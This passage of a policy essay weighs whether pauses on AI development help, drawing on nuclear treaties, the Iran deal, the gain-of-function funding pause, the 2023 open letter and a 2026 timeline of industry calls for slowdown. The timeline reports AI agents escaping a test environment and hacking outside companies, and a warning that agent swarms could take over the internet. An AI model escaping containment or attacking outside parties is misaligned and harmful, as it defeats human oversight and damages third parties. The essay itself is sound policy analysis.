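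A formal treaty still has some advantage over a promise. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* argues that binding treaties are comparatively hard to leave, and notes that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty guided American missile defence policy for more than two decades before the United States withdrew in 2002. But the United States also left treaties on medium-range missiles in 2019 and surveillance flights in 2020 (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2024). Missiles and warheads also change slowly, whereas AI might change so much over a similar period that a treaty's negotiators would barely recognise the technology it covers.

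The Iran nuclear deal is a much worse precedent. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium and unusually close monitoring from January 2016, and the United States left in May 2018. During the deal, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months before it. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and cut back inspectors' access in 2021. By early 2023, an American defence official put the time needed at about 12 days.

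Iran therefore ended up closer to a bomb than it had been before the deal, as the catch-up argument predicts. This was partly because the deal had allowed Iran to continue some research on better centrifuges, but Iran also stepped up its work in response to renewed American sanctions. The deal postponed the danger for about three years, and most of the extra monitoring disappeared soon afterwards.

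Officials came closer to using the time as planned during the American pause on certain virus experiments. In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. During the pause, officials commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, and an advisory board proposed rules for future funding. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a framework for reviewing such experiments before funding them.

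The framework stayed in place, but reviewers applied it to only a handful of projects in its first few years, and critics complained that its scope was too narrow. After the COVID pandemic renewed interest in the subject, the Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025, Trump ordered a new pause and told officials to replace that policy. The three years of work that produced the framework had not led to lasting agreement about which experiments were too dangerous.

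In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. Still, by the end of that year, Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety, Britain and the United States had announced safety institutes, and President Biden had issued an executive order on AI.

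The letter may have helped, but it's hard to say how much, because the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed politicians. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The British institute, the UK AISI, survived a change of government and name, and tested Mythos 5 in 2026. It had its own staff and a job that successive governments wanted done. Institutions can evidently grow without a pause, so a pause deserves credit only for what would not have happened otherwise.

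### Whether concern grew with time or with events

Concern about AI rose quickly in 2026, but the order of events suggests that something other than waiting caused the rise. The table's events up to July come from Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its Mythos model can find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades |
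| 4 June | Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of its code and calls for a way to coordinate a global pause |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies |
| 28 July | Employees of leading AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and the other leading companies support it |
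| November | Amodei proposes a legal wait between models, and OpenAI's leaders propose limits on superintelligence |

No leading company slowed down after the 2023 letter. More than three years later, the industry's position changed within about five months, during which stronger models appeared and some caused harm. Altman called the Hugging Face incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its training.

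Rapid progress seems to have worried people even without an accident. Anthropic made its June proposal before OpenAI's agents broke out, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) attributes the proposal to a worry that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight. The July letter appeared only a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, so the organisers had probably started before the disclosure.

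Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures on the letter by early August, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

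thezvi emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter's signatories were not asking for a change of pace now. One of them, Dean W. Ball, said in a comment quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Such signatures are evidence of worry, but not of support for a delay of several years.

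In September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Amodei had just warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Because he argued from a danger he expected soon, some of the support may fade if the six months pass without a disaster.

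China is also moving toward AI regulation, though its reasons are harder to identify. On 3 November, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such laws could provide Chinese inspectors and standards for a later deal, but they would not commit China to slowing down.

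Time may still have helped by letting people prepare. Alexander borrows the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that the people who succeed then have a plausible plan ready. In 2023, Britain founded the institute that later tested Mythos 5, and researchers had spent years working out how governments might verify a slowdown. On this view, frightening events persuade governments to use the plans and trained people that quiet years produced.

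A delay that works well can lose public support, because governments that stop the training of stronger models also stop many of the events that made people want the delay. Voters would see fewer alarming incidents each year, while companies and investors would continue to bear the cost. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a long halt would have powerful opponents from the beginning. A managed slowdown would keep producing evidence of danger, because researchers would still be testing stronger systems, but it would carry a greater risk that a test went wrong.
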